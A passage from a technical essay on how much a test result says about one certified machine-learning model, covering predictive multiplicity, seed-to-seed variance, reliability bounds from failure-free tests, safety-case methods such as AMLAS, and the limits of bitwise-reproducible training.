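Marx and colleagues want developers to report ambiguity and discrepancy alongside test error. They recommend no general remedy, so that the people involved can decide case by case, perhaps by giving the favourable answer to anyone with conflicting predictions or by not deploying the model. Others average the models or refer disputed cases to a person. Ali and colleagues choose a model at random for each decision, with probabilities set to equalise error rates between groups among the cases where the models disagree. Most people in those cases then have some chance of a favourable result.

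Singh and Castillo give each prisoner the lowest risk score that any model in the pool assigns, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with their basic scoring systems, this raised test accuracy from 64.6% to 71.2% and cut the false alarm rate from 43.0% to 27.8%. It also raised the share of reoffenders the system missed from 17.0% to 31.1%.

The gain in accuracy is weak evidence for the policy. About 55% of the training cases were reoffenders, but only 29% of the test cases were, because people released recently could be included in the training data only if they had already returned to prison. Models trained on such data overestimate risk, so almost any rule that lowers scores would raise accuracy. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to reoffenders and everyone else, rose only from 70.0% to 70.6%. The better argument for the policy is that the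 institution, not the prisoner, should bear the consequences of uncertainty about the model.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, try to make the models themselves agree. Their main method, pairwise reconciliation, relies on the fact that when two models differ substantially over a group of cases, recorded outcomes can show which one fits worse. The procedure finds the two models that disagree most on a validation set, a separate set of labelled cases, and selects the cases where one gives clearly higher probabilities than the other. It then shifts the worse model's predictions on those cases by

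$$z = \lambda(\bar y-\bar f)+(1-\lambda)(\bar m-\bar f),$$

where $\bar f$ is the worse model's average prediction, $\bar y$ the observed rate of positive outcomes, $\bar m$ the average prediction of the whole pool, and λ a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose two models average 0.6 and 0.3 on these cases, the pool averages 0.45, and 35% of the outcomes are positive. With λ at 0.5, the first model's predictions fall by 0.2. The procedure keeps the change only if it reduces the model's error on the validation cases, and applies the same shift to new cases where the two models disagree in the same direction.

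Haghighat and colleagues tested this method on 25 models for each of four tasks, including the COMPAS data. After it was applied, pairs of models gave probabilities more than 0.05 apart 91% to over 99% less often. Accuracy ranged from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher than that of the models' average. A second method, local patching, corrects a model whose errors on similar validation cases mostly go in one direction. Used alone, it lowered accuracy on all four tasks. A third, outlier correction, changes labels that strongly contradict the pool's average prediction, which could also erase rare but genuine cases.

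Part of the agreement comes from the formula itself, whose second term pulls every corrected model towards the pool's average. Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge that reconciliation can't fix a bias that all the models share. Their disagreement measures also compare models within a single run of the procedure. A developer who started with a different pool or validation set might get different reconciled predictions, and comparing the final predictions of several complete runs would show how much arbitrariness remains.

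## What a test result establishes about one certified model

A manufacturer may argue that the other equally good models its pipeline could have returned are irrelevant, because it tested the exact frozen weights that the authority approves and the device uses. Whether this argument holds depends on what the manufacturer is claiming.

### Claims about a model and claims about a pipeline

A model claim is about one frozen set of weights, for example that this classifier fails on at most 0.1% of cases like those in its test. A pipeline claim is about the models a pipeline tends to produce, for example that nine out of ten of them would meet that limit.

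Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, drew this distinction for research on BERT. Most researchers download one pretrained copy, and their conclusions apply to that copy but not necessarily to the procedure that produced it. To study the procedure, Sellam and colleagues pretrained 25 new copies with different starting weights and data orders. Each took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. If $L(s)$ is the performance of the model from seed $s$, they estimate

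$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{S}[L(S)],$$

the average over all seeds. For a certified model the relevant quantity is $L(s)$ for the one seed that the manufacturer used, which may be far from θ.

Some common methods estimate a property of the training pipeline even when the developer wants to know about one model. In cross-validation, a developer divides the data into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each part. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, the result estimates the average error of models trained on other datasets from the same population, not the error of the model at hand. A developer who tests a model and then retrains it on all the data before release has a similar problem, because nobody has tested the released weights.

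Comparisons between training methods, like those Sanchez and colleagues analysed, are claims about the training pipeline, so they have to account for the random seed. A manufacturer doesn't need to account for it if it only wants to show that its frozen model meets a threshold on the test distribution.

### What 3,000 tests without a failure prove

Suppose a frozen model handles 3,000 held-out cases without a failure. If its true failure rate on the test distribution is $p$, the probability of passing $n$ independent cases is

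$$(1-p)^n.$$

A model with a failure rate of $p=0.1\%$ has just under a 5% chance of passing $n=3{,}000$ independent tests without a failure, and a model with a higher failure rate is even less likely to pass. If the model passes them all, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. In general, the limit after $n$ tests without a failure is about $3/n$.

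This calculation holds for any fixed weights, however they were trained, even if every other seed would have given a model that fails half the time.

Engineers have long used the same reasoning for ordinary software. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites the protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, which was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. By the formula above, about 4,600 demands without a failure would support that figure with 99% confidence. Flight-control software for civil aircraft may be limited to one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years on one machine.

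The 95% means that a model with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the model's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on what the assessor believed about the model before the test. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reviews a method that needs only a partial prior belief and assumes the worst about everything else. If an assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the failure rate is at most 0.01%, the expected failure rate could still be 10%, because the other 10% of the probability could belong to a model that always fails. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the method's formula limits the expected rate to about 0.011%.

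Tests of other models from the same pipeline could support the assessor's 90% for the training distribution, where near-optimal models have similar error rates. They would give much less support for conditions in which those models differ.

The bound also assumes that the test cases are independent. If the 3,000 cases are video frames from 30 drives, and all the frames from a drive succeed or fail together, the developer effectively has 30 cases and the bound rises to 9.5%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation and still obtain a conservative bound.

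The inputs a model receives in use must also match the test distribution. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* points out that an estimated failure rate gives every test sample equal weight, while the actual rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs in use. Nobody knows those frequencies exactly for something as complicated as city traffic, so part of the safety argument has to be qualitative.

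### Driving in fog

Suppose the 3,000 test scenes were all clear, and a fraction $w$ of the scenes in use are foggy. The failure rate in use is

$$R_{\text{use}} = (1-w)\,R_{\text{clear}} + w\,R_{\text{fog}}.$$

If $w$ is 10%, the test limits the first term to about 0.09%. It puts no limit on $R_{\text{fog}}$, so the second term could be as large as 10%.

Suppose the pipeline was equally likely to return any of 20 models, all with the same held-out score. Twelve of them fail on 2% of foggy scenes and eight fail on 20%. The overall failure rate in use would be at most about 0.3% for one of the twelve, but could reach 2.1% for one of the eight. Since the held-out scores are equal, the held-out test leaves the chance of having one of the eight at 40%.

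The developer then tests the chosen model on 100 foggy scenes and accepts it if it fails on no more than five. A good model passes with probability 98.5%, and a bad one with probability 0.002%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model that passed is bad is

$$\frac{0.4\times 0.00002}{0.4\times 0.00002+0.6\times 0.985},$$

or about 0.001%. The size of the test matters.

| Evidence about the chosen model | Chance that it is a bad one |
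|---|---|
| Held-out test only | 40% |
| 10 foggy scenes, no failures | 8% |
| 100 foggy scenes, at most 5 failures | 0.001% |

A real developer wouldn't know that there were twelve good models and eight bad ones, but the fog test would still be useful. Even after five failures in 100 scenes, the developer could be 95% confident that this model fails on no more than about 10% of foggy scenes like those in the test.

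Passing the fog test doesn't make a model more likely to handle an unrelated shift. If five of the 20 models misread images from a new camera, and this is unrelated to how they handle fog, a model that passes the fog test still has a 25% chance of being one of the five. Results on the stress tests by D'Amour and colleagues were often unrelated in this way, so a developer can't assume that one test will cover both shifts.

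### Sister models, published models and earlier versions

Manufacturers may also want to cite tests of sister models, which come from the same pipeline with different seeds. If one of the 20 models passes the fog test, eight of the other 19 are bad, so a manufacturer that ships one of those 19 at random has a 42% chance of shipping a bad one. When the share of bad models is unknown, testing sister models helps to estimate it. If ten randomly chosen sisters all pass, the share is below 26% with 95% confidence. The shipped model could still have a one-in-four chance of being bad, whereas running it on 100 foggy scenes would test it directly.

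Results for a published architecture are even weaker evidence about a manufacturer's own version of it, because the data and settings usually differ too. When Sellam and colleagues compared their 25 copies with the original BERT, the original was better than all of them at recognising duplicate questions and worse on a reading-comprehension test. Chance may explain part of this, but the researchers also lacked the exact original training data and changed some settings.

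Test results from an earlier version of a product may not hold for a later one. A bad fix can make a program arbitrarily worse, so Littlewood recommends treating a program as new after a fix and counting only the failure-free operation since then. This applies at least as strongly to retraining, which can change every weight. In the fog example, a model retrained from a new seed has a 40% chance of being bad even if its predecessor passed the fog test. A model trained a little further from the old weights may be more similar to its predecessor, but the developer would have to check.

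*SoK* (2026) reviews product evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products. It notes that evaluating a fixed version conflicts with using a component whose version changes whenever its weights do. It adds that nobody has settled what a requirement for a classifier should state.

Littlewood and colleagues (2020) calculate how much an old system's record can support its replacement. If the old system has a known failure rate $p_A$, and an assessor has confidence $c$ that the new one is no worse, the new system's expected failure rate before testing is at most

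$$c\,p_A + (1-c).$$

With an old rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, the limit is 5.1%. It is deliberately pessimistic because it allows for a new system that always fails, which a few tests would rule out.

However, Littlewood and colleagues warn that using the old system's record as the starting belief about the new one can be too optimistic. Suppose the old system's failure rate is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. If an assessor assumes the same for the new system, its expected failure rate after 100 clean tests is 0.10%. Now suppose the new system is better, with a rate of 1% if the old system's was 10%, and 0.1% otherwise. Its expected rate after the same tests is 0.36%. This is higher because the tests would almost certainly have exposed a 10% failure rate, but a system with a 1% rate has a 37% chance of passing them.

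### Choosing the best of several seeds

The 3,000-case bound assumes that the developer chose the model before seeing the test results. Suppose a developer trains 20 models, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and tests them all on the same 3,000 cases. Each has a 5% chance of passing without a failure. If their failures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The developer could then certify that model and wrongly claim 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%.

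The developer can correct for this by dividing the 5% error allowance among the 20 models. The limit for a model that passes then becomes

$$\frac{\ln(20/0.05)}{3000} \approx 0.2\%,$$

and this holds whether or not the failures are independent.

Ordinary accuracy scores have the same problem. In Jordan's CIFAR-10 experiment, the runs that scored best on one half of the test images lost most of their lead on the other half.

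A developer can reasonably choose a seed by its score, and choosing by a stress-test score may yield a better model. But the selection score is not valid evidence of the chosen model's performance. If the developer chooses on one dataset and then tests the chosen model on 3,000 new cases, the original bound applies regardless of the other 19 models.

### Formal proofs for ten seeds

Formal proofs of robustness seem less exposed to these problems because each proof concerns a specific set of weights. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, a preliminary study, examined how much the number of proofs depends on the seed. The researchers trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits from MNIST and ten to detect frost in images of Mars, varying only the seed within each task.

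For each network, the researchers used a program to try to prove, for each of 100 test images, that changing every pixel by at most ε could not change the network's answer. They allowed five minutes per image. The table gives results for every value of ε on MNIST and three of the six on Mars. The last column is the correlation across seeds between the number of proofs on the first 50 images and the number on the other 50.

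| Task | ε | Average proofs out of 100 | Standard deviation across seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 0.73 |

The standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.057 points on MNIST and 0.198 points on Mars because training stopped once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on Mars. This makes the comparison more informative, since the networks were almost equal on the usual measure.

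With 100 images, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points. The MNIST spread is nearly six times that. On Mars the spread is mostly close to what chance could produce, which may explain the weak correlations. With only ten networks, the value of 0.31 is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

A failed attempt at a proof doesn't show that a network is fragile, because the program may have run out of time. Some of the spread may therefore come from differences in how hard the networks are to analyse.

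The researchers also compared the spread with the gains reported in eleven papers on proven robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. Each paper's largest gain was between 2.04 and 9.85 points. For Mars, they reported that the standard deviation across seeds was significantly larger than the second-largest of these gains, 8.5 points (p = 0.046). But they tested the largest of six standard deviations, which introduces the same kind of selection bias as choosing the best seed. Correcting for this raises the p-value to about 0.27. The MNIST result would remain significant after the same kind of correction.

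### "We certify the weights"

The researchers anticipated the reply that a developer can choose the network with the most proofs, since the proofs apply to that network and not to the architecture. They object that this treats the seed as a setting to tune after validation, and that a large gain from changing the seed gives little reason to think the network has learned the structure of the task.

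The proofs are still valid. If one network has more proofs than those trained with other seeds, it is proven robust on more of those images. On MNIST, choosing the network with the most proofs on one half of the images would also have given a good network for the other half, but on Mars it often might not have. The seed matters once the developer uses proofs about 100 images as evidence about other images. Testing the chosen network on new images would show whether the result carries over.

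The same distinction applies to the manufacturer's argument. The certificate covers one set of weights, so if the manufacturer has tested those weights in fog, sister models' failures in fog are irrelevant. But if the manufacturer has only a held-out score, it also has to assume something like "a model that scores this well can also handle fog". A sister model with the same score that can't handle fog is a counterexample to that assumption, whether or not the certified weights are frozen.

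Ordinary software also encounters conditions that nobody tested, but engineers can trace its code to written requirements, which they can't do with a network's weights. If other models trained the same way all behaved well, that would strengthen the case for the certified model, though they could still share a structural failure that the tests missed.

### Test evidence in a published safety-case method

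*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In the model learning stage, one of six, developers create many candidate models, score them on internal test data and choose the one that best meets the safety requirements. In one example, five candidates all exceed the minimum accuracy for each of ten kinds of object, but each is better at a different kind, so the developer has to decide which kind matters most.

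The chosen model is then verified on data that the development team has not seen. This avoids the mistake of citing the score used to select the model as evidence. Hawkins and colleagues require at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, and they want verification to be more independent for more critical models, for example by using data from other hospitals or a separate team.

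The verification argument consists of claims about the model. Its conclusion is that the model satisfies a requirement, as shown by tests or formal proofs, and one of its claims is that the test data are sufficient for the operating environment. The argument for the learning stage is partly about the pipeline. It includes claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are appropriate, with a log of the developers' decisions as evidence. But no step compares how equally good candidate models behave, so the argument doesn't establish that the pipeline reliably produces models with the required behaviour.

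If verification covers every important condition, the safety case doesn't need that pipeline claim. The weak point is the claim that the test data are sufficient. If nobody wrote a requirement for fog and the verification data contain no fog, only the learning argument supports the model's behaviour in fog, and that argument applies equally to the twelve good models and the eight bad ones. Formal proofs may not provide the missing evidence. Hawkins and colleagues note that a proof that small pixel changes don't affect the answer for one image reveals little about how the network will perform in rain.

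Repeated verification can also reintroduce selection bias. AMLAS is iterative, so developers may train another model after a failed verification. If they reuse the same 3,000 verification cases each time and every model has a 0.1% failure rate, there is the same 64% chance that at least one passes within 20 attempts, even if the developers never see the cases. They need new data for each attempt or a stricter threshold.

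AMLAS also requires developers to monitor the assumptions behind the safety case while the system is in use. In one example, a car's pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, so the car returns control to the driver when the light falls below a set level. A manufacturer could handle fog the same way instead of showing that the detector works in fog. It would then need evidence that the car recognises fog in time, and any trained model used to recognise fog would need its own tests.

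## Why bitwise-reproducible training does not remove underspecification

Retraining can change every weight, so a manufacturer might try to make it produce exactly the same weights each time. Engineers can now do this even for large language models. Reproducibility makes a training run much easier to check, but it gives the manufacturer no new reason to believe that the model handles fog.

### What two runs must share

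Bitwise-reproducible training requires more than a fixed seed. The table draws on PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), which is guidance for users of a common training library, and on *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), which sets rules for a language model whose training anyone can replay.

| What must be the same | How it can differ between runs with the same seed |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | Several libraries have their own generators, each of which needs a seed. One seed also gives different numbers on different types of chip. |
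| Order of the data | Common data loaders deal out examples differently when the number of graphics processors changes. |
| Software versions | A new release can carry out the same operation in a different way. |
| Numerical kernels, the programs for single operations | Some add numbers in whatever order parallel threads finish. A library may also time several kernels and keep the fastest, which can vary. |
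| Hardware and order of additions | Chips round differently, and the order depends on how many processors share a sum. |

PyTorch's deterministic mode replaces nondeterministic kernels with deterministic ones, and raises an error where it has no replacement. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases, platforms or even individual commits.

Donaghy and colleagues had to prescribe the arithmetic to get the same bits from CPUs and from NVIDIA and Apple GPUs. Every machine adds in the same fixed order, avoids the instruction that computes $a\times b+c$ with one rounding instead of two, and treats the tiniest numbers as zero because Apple's chips do. The $i$-th random number depends only on the seed and $i$, so it is the same whichever chip calculates it.

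Fixing the order of addition isn't enough for the 4-bit numbers that some developers use to save memory, because chips from different companies round the intermediate results differently. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead use exact sums, which come out the same in any order because nothing is rounded until the end. The chip's ordinary 32-bit arithmetic was wide enough to be exact for 99.2% of the matrix results they examined, so their method keeps the fast answer where a quick check proves it exact and uses slower arithmetic elsewhere. They trained a model with eight billion weights for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips and got identical bits.

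### What it costs

| System | What can change without changing the weights | Reported slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library | Nothing, but reruns match | 2% |
| CertiSum | Number of processors, AMD or NVIDIA chips | 12% to 61% |
| OPEN-1B | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA or Apple chips | 5.2 to 6.8 times |

The baselines differ. Rhyner and colleagues, who also collected the Megatron figure, compare their method with an inexact version of itself, using larger inputs. Donaghy and colleagues compare 8-bit reproducible training with ordinary 16-bit training. At 16 bits, their reproducible version was 12 times slower on a single machine. The overhead also affected their model. They trained it on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scores lower on benchmarks.

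Developers disagree about whether bitwise-reproducible training is practical at the largest scale. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese language model, is deterministic from end to end. In *OpGuard* (2026), Zhou, Zhao and colleagues at the University of Michigan and ByteDance consider full determinism too costly for production, if it is feasible at all.

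### Why one output is not a reason

Write the model as

$$f_s = T(z, s),$$

where $T$ is the training pipeline, $s$ the seed and $z$ everything else in the table. Once the developer has fixed all of $z$, $T$ is a function with one output for each seed, and a developer who enters 1234 always gets $f_{1234}$.

Suppose that $f_{1234}$ and $f_{1235}$ have the same held-out score, but only the first handles fog. The score is then not enough to infer how a model behaves in fog. Making $T$ a function changes neither model. It only ensures that the developer never gets $f_{1235}$ without choosing seed 1235.

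For safety evidence, the near-optimal set has to include the models that the developer would have obtained with other random seeds, unless there was a reason to choose the seed that was used. On a strict reading of the definition, reproducible training does remove underspecification, because a pipeline with everything fixed can return only one model. But on that reading, fixing an arbitrary seed is enough, even though it adds no information about fog.

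The seed therefore decides behavior that the written requirements leave open. In the two-cue classifier, no document states that the model should rely on shape more than texture, yet the seed determines whether it does. An aviation engineer should be able to trace a decision like that to a written requirement, but no requirement specifies 1234 as the seed.

Ginjala and colleagues used 1234 as one of the six seeds for their speech recogniser. A developer could have fixed any of the six in a reproducible build, including the one whose model did best on held-out recordings and worst on Common Voice, and every rebuild would have returned that same recogniser. Agreement between rebuilds isn't evidence about the model's behaviour either, because a developer who sees 100 rebuilds pass the fog test has tested one model 100 times.

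### Training without a seed

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, also objects that fixing a seed makes the randomness repeatable but leaves the result dependent on the seed. He removes the seed by calculating the starting weights from formulas, such as those for cosine waves, and ordering the training batches by a rule based on the golden ratio. Repeated runs on the same hardware gave identical weights.

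In a task of recognising heart rhythms from electrical recordings, the AUROC for one uncommon rhythm ranged from 0.766 to 0.969 across 20 seeds with random starting weights. Calculated starting weights cut that range from about 20 points to 11.5. For the rarest rhythm they cut it from 31 points to 4, but this is weak evidence about the rhythm in general because the test set held only two recordings of it. If one of them falls 60% of the way down the model's ranking, the AUROC drops by 30 points.

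The smaller ranges are a gain, but they come from the choice of starting weights rather than from determinism, since the other runs could have been deterministic too. Shkolnikov compared four formulas, with average scores between 0.955 and 0.959, and found no significant difference, so choosing a formula is as arbitrary as choosing a seed. If the chosen model misses a patient's arrhythmia, every rebuild will miss it too.

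### A change of one bit

Bitwise-reproducible training produces the same model only if its inputs are exactly the same. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 twice, changing only one initial weight in the first layer. They moved it to the next number the computer could represent, a change such as −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three epochs, one network had an accuracy of 41.3% and the other 30.9%. By the end of training, the accuracies were 90.0% and 90.1%.

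They then trained 100 networks, each with a different weight changed in this way, and measured how often pairs of networks gave different answers. The table compares this rate with the rate for networks trained with every source of randomness varied.

| Task | Disagreement after a one-bit change | Disagreement with everything random |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.6% | 10.7% |
| ImageNet (20 networks) | 20.6% | 20.7% |
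| Predicting the next word | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| MNIST digits | 0.30% | 0.56% |

Linear models were an exception, because the one-bit change altered none of their test predictions. A model can be underspecified without being unstable in this way. The linear two-cue classifier is underspecified, but a one-bit change to its starting weights moves its final weights by a similarly tiny amount. Deep networks often have both problems, so a trivial change can have the same effect as a new seed.

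Kwok and colleagues later confirmed the effect with all training noise fixed. Two copies of a network that differed in one initial weight ended up in separate basins. Reordering the neurons to align the copies didn't lower the barrier between them, which suggests that the networks compute different functions.

Kwok and colleagues found that a single change to each network had a much weaker effect when they made it 0.5% of the way through training. Summers and Dinneen still found almost the full variation when they left out randomness for the first 50 of 500 epochs, but they then let it continue until the end, which may explain the apparent disagreement about timing. Fine-tuning was orders of magnitude more stable than training from scratch, so small changes may matter less to a manufacturer that starts from a pretrained model. But stability depended on the task, and in some cases more pretraining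 made a language model less stable.

### A corrected label and a library update

Suppose a manufacturer has a reproducible build for a driving classifier, which trains on 100,000 images for 100 epochs in batches of 100. The certified model has passed its 3,000 held-out cases and the fog test. Someone then finds a mislabeled training image, so the manufacturer corrects the label and rebuilds with the same seed.

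The new run matches the old one bit for bit until the image with the corrected label first appears, on average about 500 steps into a run of 100,000. The correction changes one of the 100 terms that the optimiser averages at that step, which is a far larger disturbance than changing one bit. The image also returns in every later epoch. Neither Summers and Dinneen nor Kwok and colleagues corrected a label, but Summers and Dinneen argue that anything that alters the weights, including a slight change to an input or a gradient, causes at least as much variation as the one-bit change.

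If they are right, the rebuilt model is in effect a model trained with a new seed, even though the configuration file still contains the old one. The fog test is then no longer evidence for the rebuilt model, and the held-out score probably won't show the change.

Deleting the image would change the run even more, because shuffling a shorter list with the same seed gives a different order. Donaghy and colleagues join the training text into one long stream and cut it into pieces of fixed length, so removing one document would move the boundaries of every later piece.

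The manufacturer can easily rerun its recorded tests on the new weights, but it can't easily repeat months of test driving or a year of safe operation. The records of both come from weights no longer in the product.

A library update can have the same effect without any change to the data. If the new version rounds differently, the weights diverge from the first step, when networks are most sensitive. But many updates don't change the result. Zhou and colleagues matched runs bit for bit across several versions of their code, and across different training systems that carried out the same model computation. Exact sums like those of Rhyner and colleagues should also keep a build's result the same after updates that only reorder additions.

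A reproducible build is very useful here because the manufacturer can rebuild after an update and compare the weights. If they are identical, the product still contains the certified model and all the test evidence still applies. If any bit differs, the manufacturer has a new model to test. Without reproducible training, it could not establish that the weights are unchanged.

### Audits, debugging and controlled experiments

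The idea of a reproducible build comes from free software. Hatta (2026) explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that anyone who starts from the same declared source code and tools should get an identical program, so that a compromised build server can't secretly add anything. He wants the same for AI, because publishing the code, data and settings isn't enough to let anyone check that they produced the released weights.

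An auditor who reruns ordinary training gets slightly different weights and can't tell whether the cause is rounding or a few hidden examples that plant a backdoor. Donaghy and colleagues publish a hash (a short fingerprint) of the training state after every step, so an auditor can replay any step on an ordinary computer and compare fingerprints. Replaying the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so the researchers want many auditors to share the work. Together, the auditors have to check almost every step. If someone had tampered with one step in 100,000, auditors who checked 1,000 steps at random would have a 1% chance of finding it.

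A matching hash proves that the declared data and procedure produced the weights, but not that the data were suitable. Donaghy and colleagues accept that auditing doesn't remove a model's biases.

Comparing runs exactly also helps to find faults. In one ByteDance run on about a thousand graphics processors, an alert went off after more than 3,000 steps, and experts couldn't find the cause in five days. The cause was a kernel that occasionally corrupted a few rows of numbers. The faulty run's loss first differed from a correct run's by about 0.00001, which looks like harmless noise. Zhou and colleagues fingerprint the results of each operation in two runs and look for the first mismatch. They report diagnosing 20 faults this way, in minutes instead of days.

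Deterministic training also lets researchers vary one thing at a time, as Summers and Dinneen did. Ginjala and colleagues hadn't forced deterministic kernels, so they couldn't attribute the variation across seeds that remained without dropout to data order alone. But a controlled comparison with one run per condition can mislead. If a developer corrects some labels, keeps the seed and gains 0.1 points, the correction caused the gain, but a one-bit change to any weight could have produced a similar one.

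### When a frozen and tested model is enough

A manufacturer could reply that a frozen, reproducible and fully tested model needs nothing more, and for a small enough task this is right. A classifier with 20 yes-or-no inputs has 1,048,576 possible inputs. If the manufacturer has checked the classifier's answer to each one, there is no untested behaviour that could depend on the seed.

For a larger task, the reply holds if the manufacturer has tested every behaviour that the safety case relies on, under every condition of use, using cases that played no part in choosing the model. The system also has to reliably detect when it is outside those conditions and then stop relying on the model.

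The device must also compute what the tested model computed, which freezing the weights doesn't guarantee. Rhyner and colleagues ran the same language model on two GPUs and then on four, before any training, and some of its predicted words changed. 18 times as many words changed with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

If all these conditions hold, the argument that the model behaves safely depends entirely on the tests. It would be just as strong if the manufacturer had lost the seed and could never rebuild the model.

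## Multi-seed evaluation and variance reporting as assurance evidence

A manufacturer that never changes its model can rely on tests of the frozen weights, but most manufacturers will retrain at some point. To find out what the pipeline is likely to produce next time, they can train several models with it and measure how much the models differ.

### What to vary and what to hold fixed

The right design depends on what the manufacturer plans to do with the pipeline.

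| Plan | Vary between runs | Keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild on nearly the same data | Starting weights, data order, dropout, random changes to images | Training data and settings |
| Retrain on newly collected data | All of these and the sample of training data | Settings |
| Retune and retrain | All of these and the search for good settings | The search method and type of model |

In all three cases, the manufacturer should choose the test cases, stress tests and acceptance limits before the first run and keep them the same for every run. It should report every run, but count those with poor held-out scores separately, because it would notice such a failure after a real retraining and would not ship the model.

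Many researchers vary only the seed. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) considers it risky to compare methods using the resulting scores, or to fix one seed for replicability. More than half of the 85 computational linguistics papers he examined used seeds in a risky way. He advises tuning the seed like any other setting. This may produce a better model, but certifying the best of several seeds introduces selection bias.

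In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much variance is missed when only the seed changes. They used five tasks, including image classification and two language tasks with BERT. For each source of randomness, they trained 200 models, varying that source and fixing the others. Resampling the data had the largest effect. Changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance, about the same as changing the data order. They also ran 20 independent hyperparameter searches with each of three search methods, using 200 trials per search. On average, the search added as much variance as the starting weights did.

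The data result is less relevant to safety than it looks, because each resample changed both the training set and the test set. On the three classification tasks, a simple model of test noise that treats each test case as an independent coin flip roughly matched the measured spread. Much of the variation from data resampling, the largest source, therefore came from the limited size of the test set. A manufacturer that wants to know how a new batch of training data would change its model should resample only the training data.

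### Seed variance and test-sampling error

Let $y_{sj}$ be 1 if the model from run $s$ fails on test case $j$, and 0 if it doesn't. A standard decomposition is

$$y_{sj} = \mu + a_s + c_j + e_{sj},$$

where $\mu$ is the pipeline's average failure rate, $a_s$ is how much worse than average run $s$ is, $c_j$ is how much harder than average case $j$ is, and $e_{sj}$ is what remains, such as a case that one model happens to miss. If these three parts have variances $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the average failure rate over $K$ runs on the same $n$ cases has variance

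$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{Kn}.$$

Adding test cases does nothing to the first term, and adding runs does nothing to the second. For a single run the variance is

$$\sigma_a^2+\frac{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_e^2}{n},$$

and the usual confidence interval for one model covers only the second part.

In the fog example, twelve of the 20 possible models fail on 2% of foggy scenes and eight fail on 20%, so the standard deviation across seeds, $\sigma_a$, is 8.8 percentage points regardless of how many scenes are tested. The standard deviation from test sampling is about 2.8 points with 100 foggy scenes and 0.5 points with 3,000.

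If the manufacturer pooled the two parts for 100 scenes, it would report an error of about 9.2 points, which is the wrong figure for either purpose. The certified model's seed is fixed, so only the test-sampling part applies to it, and testing on more scenes would reduce that part. The next retrained model will have a new seed, and more testing of the current model will not reduce the 8.8 points. Ginjala and colleagues keep the two parts separate in their speech study. They also checked their test-sampling intervals by resampling whole speakers instead of single recordings, since recordings of one person tend to succeed or fail together. The intervals hardly changed, because the 8,998 recordings came from 6,048 speakers. If a test set's frames came from only a few dozen drives, resampling whole drives would change the intervals more.

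Even the spread across runs includes some test noise. On a shared test set, the scores of different runs have variance $\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2/n$, and Jordan's correction for independent errors removes the second term. This correction makes a large difference to one of the best-known seed experiments. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds per run. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points and a range of 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard noted that selective conferences accept papers for improvements of that size, and concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others.

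That conclusion is doubtful. The best and worst of 10,000 draws from a bell curve are usually about 7.7 standard deviations apart, which is 1.8 points here, so the best and worst seeds are no further apart than chance would put them. Jordan's rule of thumb, which estimates the variance as the error rate divided by $2n$, predicts a standard deviation of 0.22 points from test noise alone. The rule is exact only for two classes and overstates the noise for ten, but it suggests that most of the spread would have appeared even if all 10,000 networks had been equally accurate. A developer who adopted Picard's best seed would probably do little better than average on new images.

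Picard's warning about published results still holds. He notes that major computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 submissions a year and that reviewers favour high scores, so researchers as a group may be searching for seeds that happen to score well without meaning to.

### What a few runs can show

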